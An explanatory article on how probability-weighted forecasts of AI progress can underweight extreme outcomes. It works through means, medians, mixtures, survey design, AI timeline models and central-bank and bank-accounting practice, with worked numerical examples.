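# Tail-risk underweighting in probability-weighted forecasts of AI capability

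## What is a probability-weighted forecast, and how could it underweight the tail?

A probability-weighted forecast combines several possible futures into one figure, weighting each by its probability. AI forecasters often use this method because nobody knows how fast AI will advance, and a single projected path would hide that uncertainty. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 69 economists about AI progress and the US economy. On average, the economists put a 61% probability on moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, yet their median forecast of annual economic growth was 2.5%, barely above the recent five-year average of 2.39%.

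The two figures may be compatible, or they may be a sign of underweighting, which means giving extreme outcomes less influence on a forecast than the evidence or the forecaster's own stated beliefs warrant. Distinguishing the two cases requires a few definitions and one calculation.

### Scenarios and the forecasts attached to them

A scenario describes a possible future that someone can assign a probability to. Karger and colleagues wrote three for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days. In the rapid one, no human freelance engineer can outperform it, and autonomous AI researchers compress years of work into months or even days.

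The baseline is the path a forecaster treats as the default, usually a continuation of the recent trend. For US growth, that would mean another five years at about 2.4%. A conditional forecast assumes a given scenario comes true ("if AI progress is rapid, growth will be 3.3%"). An overall forecast, which surveys usually call unconditional, doesn't assume any particular scenario ("growth will be 2.5%").

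Central banks have used the same distinctions for decades. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, describes conditional forecasts as "what-ifs" drawn from some part of the overall distribution of outcomes. In April 2026 the Bank published three scenarios for inflation and no central forecast. Taylor points out that scenarios alone cannot provide a baseline probability distribution. A reader who wanted a single inflation figure therefore had to weight the three scenarios themselves.

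A scenario can be worth writing even when it is unlikely. *AI 2027* is a detailed narrative in which AI development accelerates out of control within a few years. Eli Lifland, one of its co-authors, said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that detail produces specific hypotheses that are useful to work through. A forecast should therefore assign a probability to a broad class of futures, such as "rapid progress", rather than to one story, since every added detail makes the story less likely.

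### Mean, median, mode and tail

Forecasters who take uncertainty seriously give a probability distribution rather than a single number, and they usually describe it by percentiles. A percentile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. For example, a forecaster whose 90th percentile for growth is 4% sees a one in ten chance of growth above 4%. The median is the 50th percentile, the mean is the average of all possible values weighted by their probabilities, and the mode is the most likely value. The tail is the far end of the distribution, which here mostly means AI progress much faster than the baseline.

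In a symmetrical, single-peaked distribution, the mean, median and mode are the same, so forecasters don't need to specify which one they are quoting. When the risks lie mostly on one side, the three differ. The financial news service MNI reported an example in *Skew in the forecasts the most surprising part of today's communication* (2024). The Bank of England's modal forecasts for inflation two and three years ahead were 1.7% and 1.5%, while its mean forecasts were 2.0% and 1.8%. The gap of 0.3 percentage points reflected the committee's view that inflation was more likely to overshoot the central path than to undershoot it. An older style of chart at the Bank could not show such a gap. According to the Bank of England's *The Inflation Report projections*, that chart gave no weight to the risks and encouraged readers to concentrate on one apparently precise projection. The Bank replaced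 it with the fan chart, which shows a range of outcomes.

Coverage of AI forecasts has also confused the mode with the median. *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten by a co-author of *AI 2027*, explained that the story stayed centered on 2027 because that was still lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's modal year, although his median had already moved to 2028. When newspapers later reported that Kokotajlo had pushed the date back, several compared the old mode with newer medians, as the group behind the scenario complained in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for human-level general AI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a smaller change than the headlines implied.

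### How the weighting works

The rule for combining scenarios is the law of total expectation. If the scenarios do not overlap and between them cover every possibility, then

overall mean = sum over all scenarios of (probability of the scenario × mean outcome in that scenario).

The result is the implied forecast, the figure that follows from a forecaster's own scenario probabilities and conditional forecasts. In an invented example, a forecaster has to predict the factor by which the time horizon of the best AI model will grow over some period. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

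| Scenario | Probability | Mean growth factor | Probability × factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 5 | 1.5 |
| Moderate (the baseline) | 60% | 10 | 6.0 |
| Rapid | 10% | 100 | 10.0 |
| Overall mean | | | 17.5 |

The rapid scenario has a tenth of the probability but contributes more than half of the mean. If the outcomes within each scenario cluster closely around that scenario's mean, the overall median is near 10, and it would stay near 10 even if the rapid factor were 1,000. So a forecaster who answers "about tenfold" is right if asked for the median but makes a large error if asked for the mean.

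The weighted average also depends on the unit. In doublings, the three scenarios are about 2.3, 3.3 and 6.6, and their weighted average is about 3.4, or roughly tenfold. The tail has little effect on this average, even though no one neglected it.

The same weighting applies to the probability of an extreme result. Suppose that growth by a factor above 30 is certain under rapid progress, has a 1% chance under moderate progress and is impossible under slow progress. The overall chance is then 10.6%, with 10% from rapid progress and 0.6% from moderate progress, so the forecaster's 90th percentile must be at least 30. A forecast with a median of 10 and a 90th percentile of 15 would have a sound median but underweight the tail.

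### Three different faults

"Underweighting the tail" can describe three separate mistakes, and the invented forecaster could make any of them.

The forecaster may give the rapid scenario too low a probability. If the evidence warranted 20% instead of 10%, with the difference taken from the moderate scenario, the overall mean would be 26.5 rather than 17.5.

Or a forecaster may give the scenario the right probability but imagine too mild an outcome within it. If rapid progress meant a factor of 300, the mean would be 37.5. The forecaster may also have a reasonable central estimate but too narrow a range around it. The top scenario in any set is especially prone to this error because it has no upper limit. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two respondents who agree on where "rapid" begins may picture progress just past that threshold or far beyond it, and that the survey's scenarios may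 not capture the most extreme beliefs about AI. Economic forecasts can also be too mild because they underestimate how much a given level of AI capability would affect the economy. Even assuming rapid progress, no group in the survey forecast growth close to the roughly 30% a year that some economic literature discusses. Those forecasts could reflect sober judgment or this error, and the growth figures alone don't show which.

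The remaining possibility is that the forecaster states both the probability and the outcome well but fails to carry them into the overall forecast. They stand by every row of the table but, when asked for the overall mean, answer 10 or 11. That answer stays too close to the baseline and gives too little weight to a scenario they described minutes earlier. One plausible cause is anchoring, the tendency to start from a salient number and adjust too little from it.

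A forecaster who gives the tail too low a probability, or assumes its outcomes would be milder than they would be, is wrong about the world. Failed carry-over is an inconsistency with the forecaster's own beliefs, so it can happen whether the scenarios are good or bad.

### What evidence would reveal each fault

A single event gives little evidence about whether a probability was too low. The survey asks for the chance that an expert panel at the end of 2030 will pick a given scenario as the best match for the world. The economists gave the rapid scenario 14% on average. The panel picking it would not prove them wrong, since events with a 14% probability should happen about one time in seven. A fair test needs either many forecasts, to check whether events given 14% happen about 14% of the time, or outside evidence about the pace of AI.

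Early results can hint at whether a forecast was too low. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 a separate panel forecast the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the evaluation organization METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months of the year left, that result suggests the median forecast was low. It is weaker evidence about the tail, because half of all results land above the median even for a perfect forecaster. Judging the tail would require comparing results with the upper percentiles over many questions.

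Testing for mild outcomes is harder still because a conditional forecast can be checked against events only if its condition comes true. If AI progress turns out moderate, nobody will ever learn from events whether 3.3% was the right growth figure for a rapid world. When the condition fails, rerunning the model with the conditions that actually occurred can sometimes help. Taylor describes how Bank of England staff did this to examine the Bank's large errors on inflation after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They fed the energy prices and other conditions that actually followed into the models behind the August 2021 forecast, and much of the peak error disappeared. The models had linked energy prices to inflation reasonably well, and the main problem was the forecast's assumed path for energy prices. AI forecasters have no comparable model that has already been through a period of rapid progress,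 so their outside evidence has to come from history, theory and whatever partial effects are measurable now.

Failed carry-over can be detected without waiting to see what happens. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked AI language models logically related questions and checked whether the answers were consistent. One of their ten checks applies the weighting rule to two scenarios. The probability of an event must equal its probability if a condition holds, times the chance that the condition holds, plus its probability if the condition fails, times the chance that it fails. They scored each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the contradictory answers. Small inconsistencies score low on this measure, and the threshold for failing a check is roughly equivalent to giving two rival outcomes probabilities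 that add up to 110%.

Language models with more consistent answers also tended to forecast more accurately, and for some checks on conditional probabilities the correlation exceeded 0.9. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to remove contradictions, the answers passed the checks used in the adjustment and the forecasts got no better. This is to be expected, because a forecaster can be perfectly coherent while giving rapid progress a probability of zero.

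Applying this check to people's forecasts raises two problems. First, the weighting rule holds for means, but surveys mostly collect medians. Karger and colleagues computed their implied forecasts by assuming that the two are equal. This is harmless for a symmetrical distribution but badly wrong for the invented forecaster above, whose honest median of 10 would look like a shortfall from 17.5. A weaker test avoids this problem, because the overall median, like the overall mean, must lie between the lowest and highest conditional ones. Second, a contradiction does not show which number is wrong. If an overall forecast is lower than the implied one, the forecaster may have neglected the tail in the overall figure. They may equally have overstated the chance of rapid progress after reading a vivid description of it, in which case the overall figure was the better judgment.

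### Why the central figure is not enough

A government might be deciding how much capacity for retraining and unemployment support to prepare for 2050. In 2025, 62.6% of American adults were working or looking for work. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, economists' overall median forecast for 2050 was 58.3%, which at today's population means about 12 million fewer people in the labor force, many of them retired. If AI progress is rapid, the economists' 80% range for 2050 is 45.5% to 61%, according to the institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The bottom of that range means about 47 million fewer people in the labor force than at the 2025 rate.

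The rapid-progress scenario has a probability of 14%, and within it there is a one-in-ten chance of falling below the range, which gives a combined probability of roughly 1.4%. This figure is crude because it multiplies an average by a median, but the decision to hold a large reserve depends on probabilities like this one. Doubling the probability of rapid progress would double the figure but move the overall median only a little. Karger and colleagues accordingly write that policymakers "cannot simply plan for the median outcome".

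## Can an overall forecast close to the baseline be correct?

An overall forecast close to the baseline can be correct if it is a median. For example, a forecaster might expect the best AI model to reach a time horizon of 40 hours if the recent trend continues (the baseline), 100 hours if progress speeds up, and 1,000 hours if it jumps, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The median is 40 hours, the same as the baseline, because the baseline scenario has more than half of the probability. The mean is 0.6 × 40 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 154 hours.

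Suppose new evidence leads the forecaster to move ten percentage points of probability from the middle scenario to the top one. This doubles the probability of a jump and raises the mean to 244 hours, but the median stays at 40. A reader who saw only the two medians would conclude that the forecaster had ignored the evidence.

| Summary (hours) | 60% / 30% / 10% | 60% / 20% / 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 40 | 40 |
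| Median | 40 | 40 |
| Geometric mean (average of the logarithms, converted back to hours) | 73 | 91 |
| Mean | 154 | 244 |
| 90th percentile | 100 | 1,000 |

### Why the median is not a weighted average

Weighting the distributions of several scenarios by their probabilities produces a single distribution, called a mixture. To find its median, start from the lowest outcome and add up probability until the total reaches half. In symbols, the median is the lowest value m for which

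sum over all scenarios of (probability of the scenario × chance of an outcome at or below m in that scenario) ≥ 50%.

The running total is already 60% at 40 hours, so the search for the median stops there. The figures 100 and 1,000 don't enter the calculation. The jump scenario's 10% only has to lie above 40 hours, so a jump to 101 hours or to a million would give the same median. A weighted average also depends on how far away each outcome is. Here the weighted average of the scenario medians is 154 hours, the same as the mean, because each scenario has only one possible outcome.

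Real scenarios have a spread of outcomes. Suppose each one follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two-thirds of its outcomes within a factor of two of its median. Moving the ten points then raises the mixture's median from about 60 hours to about 64 and its mean from about 196 to 310, so the median responds to the tail, but only slightly.

The median can also move a long way when the tail has not changed. If the probability of the baseline scenario drops from 60% to 49% and the middle scenario gains the difference, the median in the single-outcome version rises from 40 to 100 hours, while the mean rises only from 154 to 161. A large revision in a published median is therefore poor evidence that the forecaster has changed their mind about extreme outcomes.

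The median of a mixture is close to the weighted average of the scenario medians when each scenario is roughly symmetrical and the scenarios overlap heavily. The economists' growth forecasts nearly meet these conditions. Karger and colleagues report pooled 10th-to-90th percentile ranges for growth in 2030 of 1.21% to 6.42% under rapid progress and 0.73% to 4.56% overall, so most of the first range lies inside the second. Replacing growth of 2.5% with 3.3%, the economists' median for rapid progress, in 14% of futures adds only about 0.11 percentage points to the mean. Treating medians as means therefore introduces little error here. The error could be larger for the survey's AI experts, some of whom forecast growth well above the 10% cap that Karger and colleagues applied to the pooled distributions. It can be very large for time horizons, where one scenario may be 25 times another.

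### Which summary suits which use

The best single forecast depends on how much harm an error does. If the harm grows with the square of the error, the best forecast is the mean. If it grows in proportion to the error, equally in both directions, the best forecast is the median. If forecasting too low does more harm than forecasting too high, the best forecast is an upper percentile.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed that a correct forecast of the mean can score worse than a constant guess when the scoring rule is absolute error. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, a statistician who knew how the price was generated forecast its true mean every day, while a pessimist always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. The median minimizes expected absolute error, and the price was so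 skewed that its median was only 0.455 times its mean. When the statistician forecast the median instead, the error fell to 0.86. Under squared error, the statistician's original forecasts scored better than the pessimist's, 5.07 against 7.61.

The same problem arises in the time-horizon example, where an answer of 40 hours has an expected absolute error of 114 hours and an answer of 154 hours has one of 169. A forecasting contest scored by absolute error would therefore lead honest forecasters to answer with the baseline, even if they took the jump seriously. Vague questions add to the problem. Gneiting cites a warning by the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams that people asked for their "best prediction", with no definition of "best", may report means, modes, medians or other percentiles.

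Suppose an evaluator tests AI models on tasks as long as their time horizon and pays skilled humans to do the same tasks for comparison. Longer tasks cost more, so the evaluator should budget for the mean, 154 hours. Someone who wants to bet at even odds on whether the horizon will exceed some figure needs the median. The mode suits a planner who wants to work through one concrete future in detail.

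The evaluator also has to prepare the tasks in advance. If each hour of shortfall is nine times as bad as an hour of excess, preparing for the 90th percentile minimizes the expected loss. With the original probabilities, 100 hours, 1,000 hours and anything in between are equally good choices, but after the ten-point shift 1,000 hours is clearly the best.

The mean has its own drawback, since 154 hours matches none of the scenarios. It is too high for two of them and far too low for the third. The Bank of England allowed for a similar problem when it introduced its fan chart. Its staff normally drew a distribution with one peak, but noted that two distinct and almost equally likely scenarios could call for two peaks. In such cases, the scenarios and their probabilities are more useful than any single number.

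### What official forecasters publish

When forecasters each submit a mode, the range of their submissions measures their disagreement but leaves out the uncertainty they share. For the US Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025), policymakers submitted projections of the "most likely outcomes" for growth, unemployment and inflation. The Fed releases the median, central tendency and range of these submissions, according to the FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026). Eighteen policymakers took part in June 2026. If all eighteen had held the invented forecaster's beliefs about time horizons, each would have submitted 40 hours. The median would have been 40 and the range 40 to 40, even though everyone saw a one in ten chance of 1,000.

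The format may change. Saphir (2026) reported in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review* that the Fed's new chairman, Kevin Warsh, submitted no interest-rate projection in June 2026.

The Bank of England long published the mode as its central projection, along with the information needed to recover the mean. Staff based the central projection on the most likely assumptions. Where a risk was lopsided, they ran a model with an alternative assumption, and the policy committee gave that alternative a probability. In 1997, for example, several building societies became banks and their customers received windfall payments. The Bank expected people to spend only a small part of the money in the first year, but thought spending was much more likely to exceed that amount than fall short of it. Staff multiplied the effect of each alternative by its probability and used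 the sum as the gap between the mean and the mode. A tail scenario could therefore change the mean and the shape of the fan chart without changing the central projection.

The mode and mean sometimes fell on opposite sides of the Bank's 2% inflation target. In February 2011, MNI reported, the Bank's forecast for inflation two years ahead was 1.62% by the mode and 2.02% by the mean. Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, had already criticized the choice of the mode because monetary stability was defined in terms of average inflation over a number of years, which the mode underestimated when the risks lay on the upside. Wallis also pointed out that choosing the mode implies an unrealistic "all-or-nothing" view of errors, in which a small error is as bad as a large one.

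The Bank has since changed its approach. In April 2024 a review by Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair, recommended eliminating fan charts, describing uncertainty in more qualitative terms and adding scenarios to the central forecast, according to investingLive's *BoE Gov. Bailey committed to acting on Bernake’s recommendations* (2024). Some evidence favors fan charts, which performed best overall when *Uncertainty Communication* compared them with point forecasts, ranges, dot plots and other formats in a survey experiment with experts and UK households.

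The Bank kept the charts for the time being, but they now reflect past forecast errors, as Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) explain in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*. The committee describes the balance of risks in words and no longer adjusts the charts to match, so a new worry about the tail can appear in the text without changing the published distribution.

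The central projection has also become harder to classify. According to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), it is a path that a majority of the committee accepts as a reasonable baseline, and it may differ from the outcome the committee considers most likely, partly because it takes interest rates and energy prices from financial markets. The Bank's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) added two scenarios to this baseline, one with persistently higher energy prices and one with weaker demand. Taylor has suggested that the Bank give guidance on the probabilities of its scenarios, which a reader would need to calculate a mean. Taylor also noted that staff had used the options market to place the most severe of the April 2026 scenarios at roughly the 95th percentile of energy prices.

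### Averages on a logarithmic scale

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 1,000 hours is as long as the step from 10 to 100. The tail therefore has less effect on an average of logarithms, as it did when the earlier example counted doublings. With the original weights, the average of 40, 100 and 1,000 hours is 154 hours, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, about 73 hours.

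Averaging growth rates gives a third answer. Suppose the horizon starts at 10 hours and grows at a steady rate over two equal periods. To reach 40, 100 or 1,000 hours, it must grow by a factor of 2, 3.16 or 10 in each period. The weighted average of these factors is about 3.15, which gives 99 hours after two periods. All three calculations use the same scenarios and probabilities, and the median is 40 hours in each because changing the scale does not change the order of the outcomes.

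Over long periods, the mean outcome can be much larger than the average growth rate implies. If an economy has a 99% chance of growing by 2.5% a year for 25 years and a 1% chance of growing by 30% a year, the average growth rate is 2.775%, which would roughly double the economy over that time. But the mean size of the economy after 25 years is almost nine times its starting size, because the unlikely path multiplies it by about 700.

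None of these averages is correct for every purpose. If each doubling of the time horizon matters equally, averaging logarithms is reasonable. If harms or benefits rise with the number of hours, the average should be in hours. An overall forecast of 73 hours from the invented forecaster could therefore be a sound geometric mean or an arithmetic mean that badly underweights the tail, depending on how the question was worded.

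### Comparisons that reveal underweighting

An overall median that is close to the baseline, or below the weighted average of the scenario medians, is weak evidence of underweighting. Comparing means is more informative, because the overall mean must equal the weighted average of the scenario means. Someone who gives the three scenarios their original probabilities and then puts the overall mean at 60 hours has contradicted themselves.

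Means depend heavily on how far the tail extends. If the top scenario meant 3,000 hours instead of 1,000, the implied mean would rise from 154 to 354, and a forecaster may have little basis for choosing between those figures.

Asking about a threshold avoids most of this difficulty. One could ask the forecaster for the probability that the horizon will exceed 500 hours, both overall and within each scenario. The overall answer must be 10% with single outcomes and about 9% with the spread described earlier. An overall answer of 3% would show underweighting even if the median were sound. The answer should also change with the forecaster's beliefs, rising after the ten-point shift to 20% with single outcomes and about 17% with the spread.

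Even surveys that ask only for percentiles allow a rough check. Half of a scenario's probability lies above its median, so the overall chance of exceeding that median must be at least half the scenario's probability. For the economists' rapid scenario, the overall chance of growth above 3.3% must therefore be at least 7%. Their forecast passes this check because their pooled 90th percentile is 4.56%, which puts that chance above 10%.

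The check is lenient because growth can also exceed 3.3% under slow or moderate progress. It also combines averages and medians from different people. Karger and colleagues did compare each respondent's conditional and overall forecasts, and invited people to revise answers that conflicted. The check would be stricter if each respondent also gave the probability that growth exceeds a threshold it is unlikely to cross without rapid progress, such as 10% a year.

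## How are scenarios weighted and combined in practice?

The calculations so far took the scenarios and their probabilities as given. In practice, forecasters have to write the scenarios, assign each a weight and, when several people take part, combine their answers. An extreme outcome can drop out or get too much weight at any of these steps.

### Panels that weigh described futures

The most direct method is to describe a few futures to a group of people and ask how likely each one is. The Forecasting Research Institute does this in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report the first three rounds, with 339 experts on the panel, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In the summer of 2025, the panelists estimated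 the probability of the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 that Karger and colleagues later put to economists. The experts' answers averaged 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid, with the rest on moderate. The median answer for rapid was 20%, and the middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 10% to 30%.

A panel can weigh only the scenarios described to it. LEAP offered three options and no "none of these", so an expert who expected AI to stall had to answer "slow", and one who expected something far beyond the rapid scenario had to answer "rapid". The answers therefore don't show how much of the 23% belongs to such extreme outcomes.

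Another LEAP question, about how large AI's impact would be by 2040, divided the upper end more finely. Its scale runs from "technology of the month" to an event that alters the fate of the planet. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reports, experts on average gave 24% to Level 9, which includes agriculture and the Industrial Revolution, and 11% to Level 10, whose example is the rise of humans. A scale that ended at "Level 9 or higher" would have combined these into 35%, with no separate figure for the most extreme outcome. But finer options lengthen the survey, and people tend to spread probability over whatever options they see. Murphy and colleagues also consider this scale too subjective to score, so forecasters get no feedback.

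### The dispute over LEAP's wording

Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (November 2025) that even LEAP's slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI could do many day-long software jobs, and household robots loaded dishwashers in some homes. Bouchard thought the lowest option should describe stagnation or modest progress, because respondents might otherwise anchor on an ambitious scenario, which would push their answers upward.

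Connacher Murphy, the lead author, replied in the comments that respondents were choosing the scenario that would best match reality, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Murphy said that a complete set of scenarios would have made the survey too long to answer well, that the question was not meant to capture extreme possibilities, and that other LEAP questions covered a wider range.

Readers differed widely on how demanding the slow scenario was. According to Murphy, some panelists thought AI had already reached it. Bouchard, commenting on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* by the pseudonymous writer titotal, put the chance of reaching it by the end of 2030 at well under one in 1,000. Two people can therefore give a scenario the same weight while having different futures in mind. Only an experiment, such as giving a random half of the panel a lower floor, could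 show whether the high floor raised the answers.

Bouchard also pointed out that the question did not ask for a probability. It asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, yet the report presented the average answer as a 23% chance of rapid progress. An expected vote share depends on the probability of rapid progress and on how people would vote in each case:

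expected share = (chance of rapid progress × share voting "rapid" if it happens) + (chance of no rapid progress × share voting "rapid" anyway).

Three invented experts show how much this matters.

| Expert | Chance of rapid progress | Share voting "rapid" if it happens | Share voting "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80% | 15% | 21.5% |
| B | 20% | 90% | 5% | 22% |
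| C | 35% | 60% | 2% | 22.3% |

Expert C considers rapid progress three and a half times as likely as expert A does, but their answers are almost the same. LEAP did not ask about the two voting columns, so readers cannot infer a probability from an answer of 23%. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. It is the expected share under squared error, which Murphy and colleagues use to score single-number estimates. Under absolute error, it is the median outcome, which for expert A is 15%.

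The gap between a scenario's probability and its expected vote share can be large. In an example from titotal, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects 49 of 57 panelists to vote "rapid" if it happens and 13 if it doesn't, so the expected vote is about 21, or 37% of the panel. The vote share for an unlikely scenario can easily exceed its probability because a few panelists may vote for it whatever happens. The published 23% may therefore have overstated the experts' belief in rapid progress.

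It is also unclear which question the experts answered. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted reading it as the chance that a scenario would get the most votes. Others may have ignored the voting and given their own probability of rapid progress.

The authors defended asking about a future panel because its votes can be counted, so the institute can score forecasts and reward accurate ones. People in 2030 may well disagree about whether progress was "rapid". Ezra Karger, another author, argued that the format usefully separates a stubborn panelist's own view from what that person expects peers to say. Karger also told titotal that the problem had no large effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the other results. By early December 2025 the team had revised the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to state that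 the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

Karger and colleagues avoided the vote-share problem by asking economists for the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. The economists gave rapid progress a lower average probability, 14%, which is consistent with the arithmetic above, but the two surveys also differed in their dates and respondents.

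In spring 2026, LEAP itself asked for the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a comparable cost. Panelists gave the chance that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expected this to happen if it did. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. Because this leaves a 20% chance of no AGI before 2100, the overall median is the year by which the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). The conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall median falls in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it mixes medians from different people, but quoting 2050 alone makes AGI look nearer than the answers imply.

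### Weights on rival models

Some forecasters assign weights to competing theories of what AI progress requires. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, did this in the 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. The report used six guesses from biology about how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

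| Anchor | What it assumes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model learns from tasks with quick feedback | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes longer | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes much longer | 15% |
| Genome | The model has about as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
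| Evolution | Training must match the computation of all nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%, and Cotra left the other 10% for the possibility that none of the six was right. Cotra then used forecasts of chip prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency to estimate the year in which each amount of computation would become affordable. The weighted result had a median of about 2050, which Cotra revised to about 2040 in 2022.

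Evidence could narrow the computation estimates, but Cotra chose the weights by judgment. In a mixture like this, the choice of a single weight can determine almost all of the tail probability. Suppose one model gives a 60% chance of transformative AI within ten years and all the others give 2%. If that model has a weight of 5%, the overall chance is 4.9%. Raising its weight to 15% increases the overall chance to 10.7%, with no change to any of the models.

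A mixture also cannot protect against an error that all of its models share. Cotra's anchors all treated computation as the main obstacle. The 2020 version left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, and changing the weights could not have added that route to a jump in capability.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, deliberately ignored most of what people knew about how AI works. *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021) treats the effort to build AGI as a series of trials that began in 1956 and had all failed so far. In one version each year is a trial. If the first trial has a 1 in 300 chance of success, the chance after n failures is

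1 / (300 + n).

By 2020, 64 years had counted as failures, and the formula gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson took the starting chance from reference classes, groups of comparable cases such as other ambitious research goals. Other versions counted research effort or computing power instead of years. Davidson weighted the versions to get a central estimate of about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

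Davidson also updated the weights to reflect past failures to develop AGI. For example, a version might start with a weight of 20% and assign a 50% chance to AGI before 2020, while all the others assign it almost no chance. When 2020 arrives without AGI, that version's weight falls to (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8), or about 11%. This is sound Bayesian reasoning, but it only lowers the weight of versions that predicted early AGI. A version that predicts decades of failure followed by a jump keeps its weight, so its influence depends almost entirely on the initial weight the forecaster chose.

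Forecasters have since moved on from both methods. In 2023 Davidson published a model in which AI takes over part of AI research and so speeds up its own progress, and by 2025 many forecasts extrapolated time horizons instead. The newer models still rely heavily on judgment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, reports that central estimates for AGI from models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s. It also warns that influential models lack independent validation and that the field has no resolved forecasts to check them against.

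### Simulation from uncertain parameters

A simulation generates the scenarios, so nobody has to write them in advance. The modelers write equations for AI progress and give each uncertain quantity a probability distribution. A computer then draws a value for each quantity, runs the model and repeats the process thousands of times. The share of runs in which an event happens is its probability.

The AI Futures Project released a simulation of this kind, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. Its inputs include how fast computing power grows, how long time horizons take to double, whether successive doublings get faster, and how much AI speeds up further research once it can write code and choose experiments. The output is a distribution of dates for milestones such as the full automation of coding. The modelers use data to help set some of the inputs and rely on judgment for the rest.

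In such a model, the probability of rapid progress depends on all the input distributions together and isn't set directly, so a modeler can cut off the tail without stating an opinion about it. The simplest way is to use a single best guess where there should be a range. Suppose time horizons are equally likely to double every four months or every eight. Over two years they will grow by a factor of either 64 or 8, for a mean of 36. A modeler who uses the average doubling time of six months gets a factor of 16 and assigns no probability to 64.

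Treating inputs as independent can have a similar effect. Suppose a jump requires both cheaper experiments and better research ideas, and each has a 20% chance. The chance of a jump is 4% if the two are independent, but 20% if a single breakthrough would bring both. Conversely, a modeler who links unrelated inputs will overestimate the chance of a jump.

Running a simulation more times does not account for events that its equations leave out. A model without an equation for chip supply disruptions will never simulate a war that causes one, and a model that assumes steady improvement will never simulate a sudden jump from a new training method. The AI Futures Model's creators therefore adjust its results by judgment before stating their own forecasts. These adjustments can restore a missing tail, but they also bring back the human weighting that a simulation seems to replace.

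### Banks and public institutions

Banks weight scenarios because accounting rules require it. Under IFRS 9, an international accounting standard that took effect in 2018, a bank must record the losses it expects on its loans before borrowers default. The estimate must be unbiased and weighted by probability, so a bank can't rely on the most likely outcome alone. Lloyds Banking Group, for example, has weighted its upside, base case and downside scenarios at 30% each and a severe downside at 10%.

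Suppose the losses in these scenarios would be £2 billion, £3 billion, £5 billion and £15 billion. These figures are invented, but the pattern is typical, because defaults rise faster and faster as an economy gets worse. The expected loss is then

0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = £4.5 billion.

That is 1.5 times the base case, and a third of it comes from the severe downside. In 2015, a group advising on the standard concluded that a single central scenario is not enough when losses respond nonlinearly to economic conditions.

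A forecast can underweight the tail even when the severe scenario has the right probability, if the scenario itself is too mild. A severe scenario weighted at 10% represents the worst tenth of outcomes, so its loss should equal the average loss in that tenth. If a bank instead picks a scenario at the mild edge, with a loss of £10 billion, its expected loss is £4 billion, which is too low even though the 10% weight is right. A "rapid" AI scenario has the same flaw if it describes the slowest progress that counts as rapid.

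Banks also make judgment-based adjustments for risks that their scenarios miss. Large British banks publish the loss that each scenario would imply on its own, so readers who disagree with the weights can apply different ones more easily than they can with most AI forecasts.

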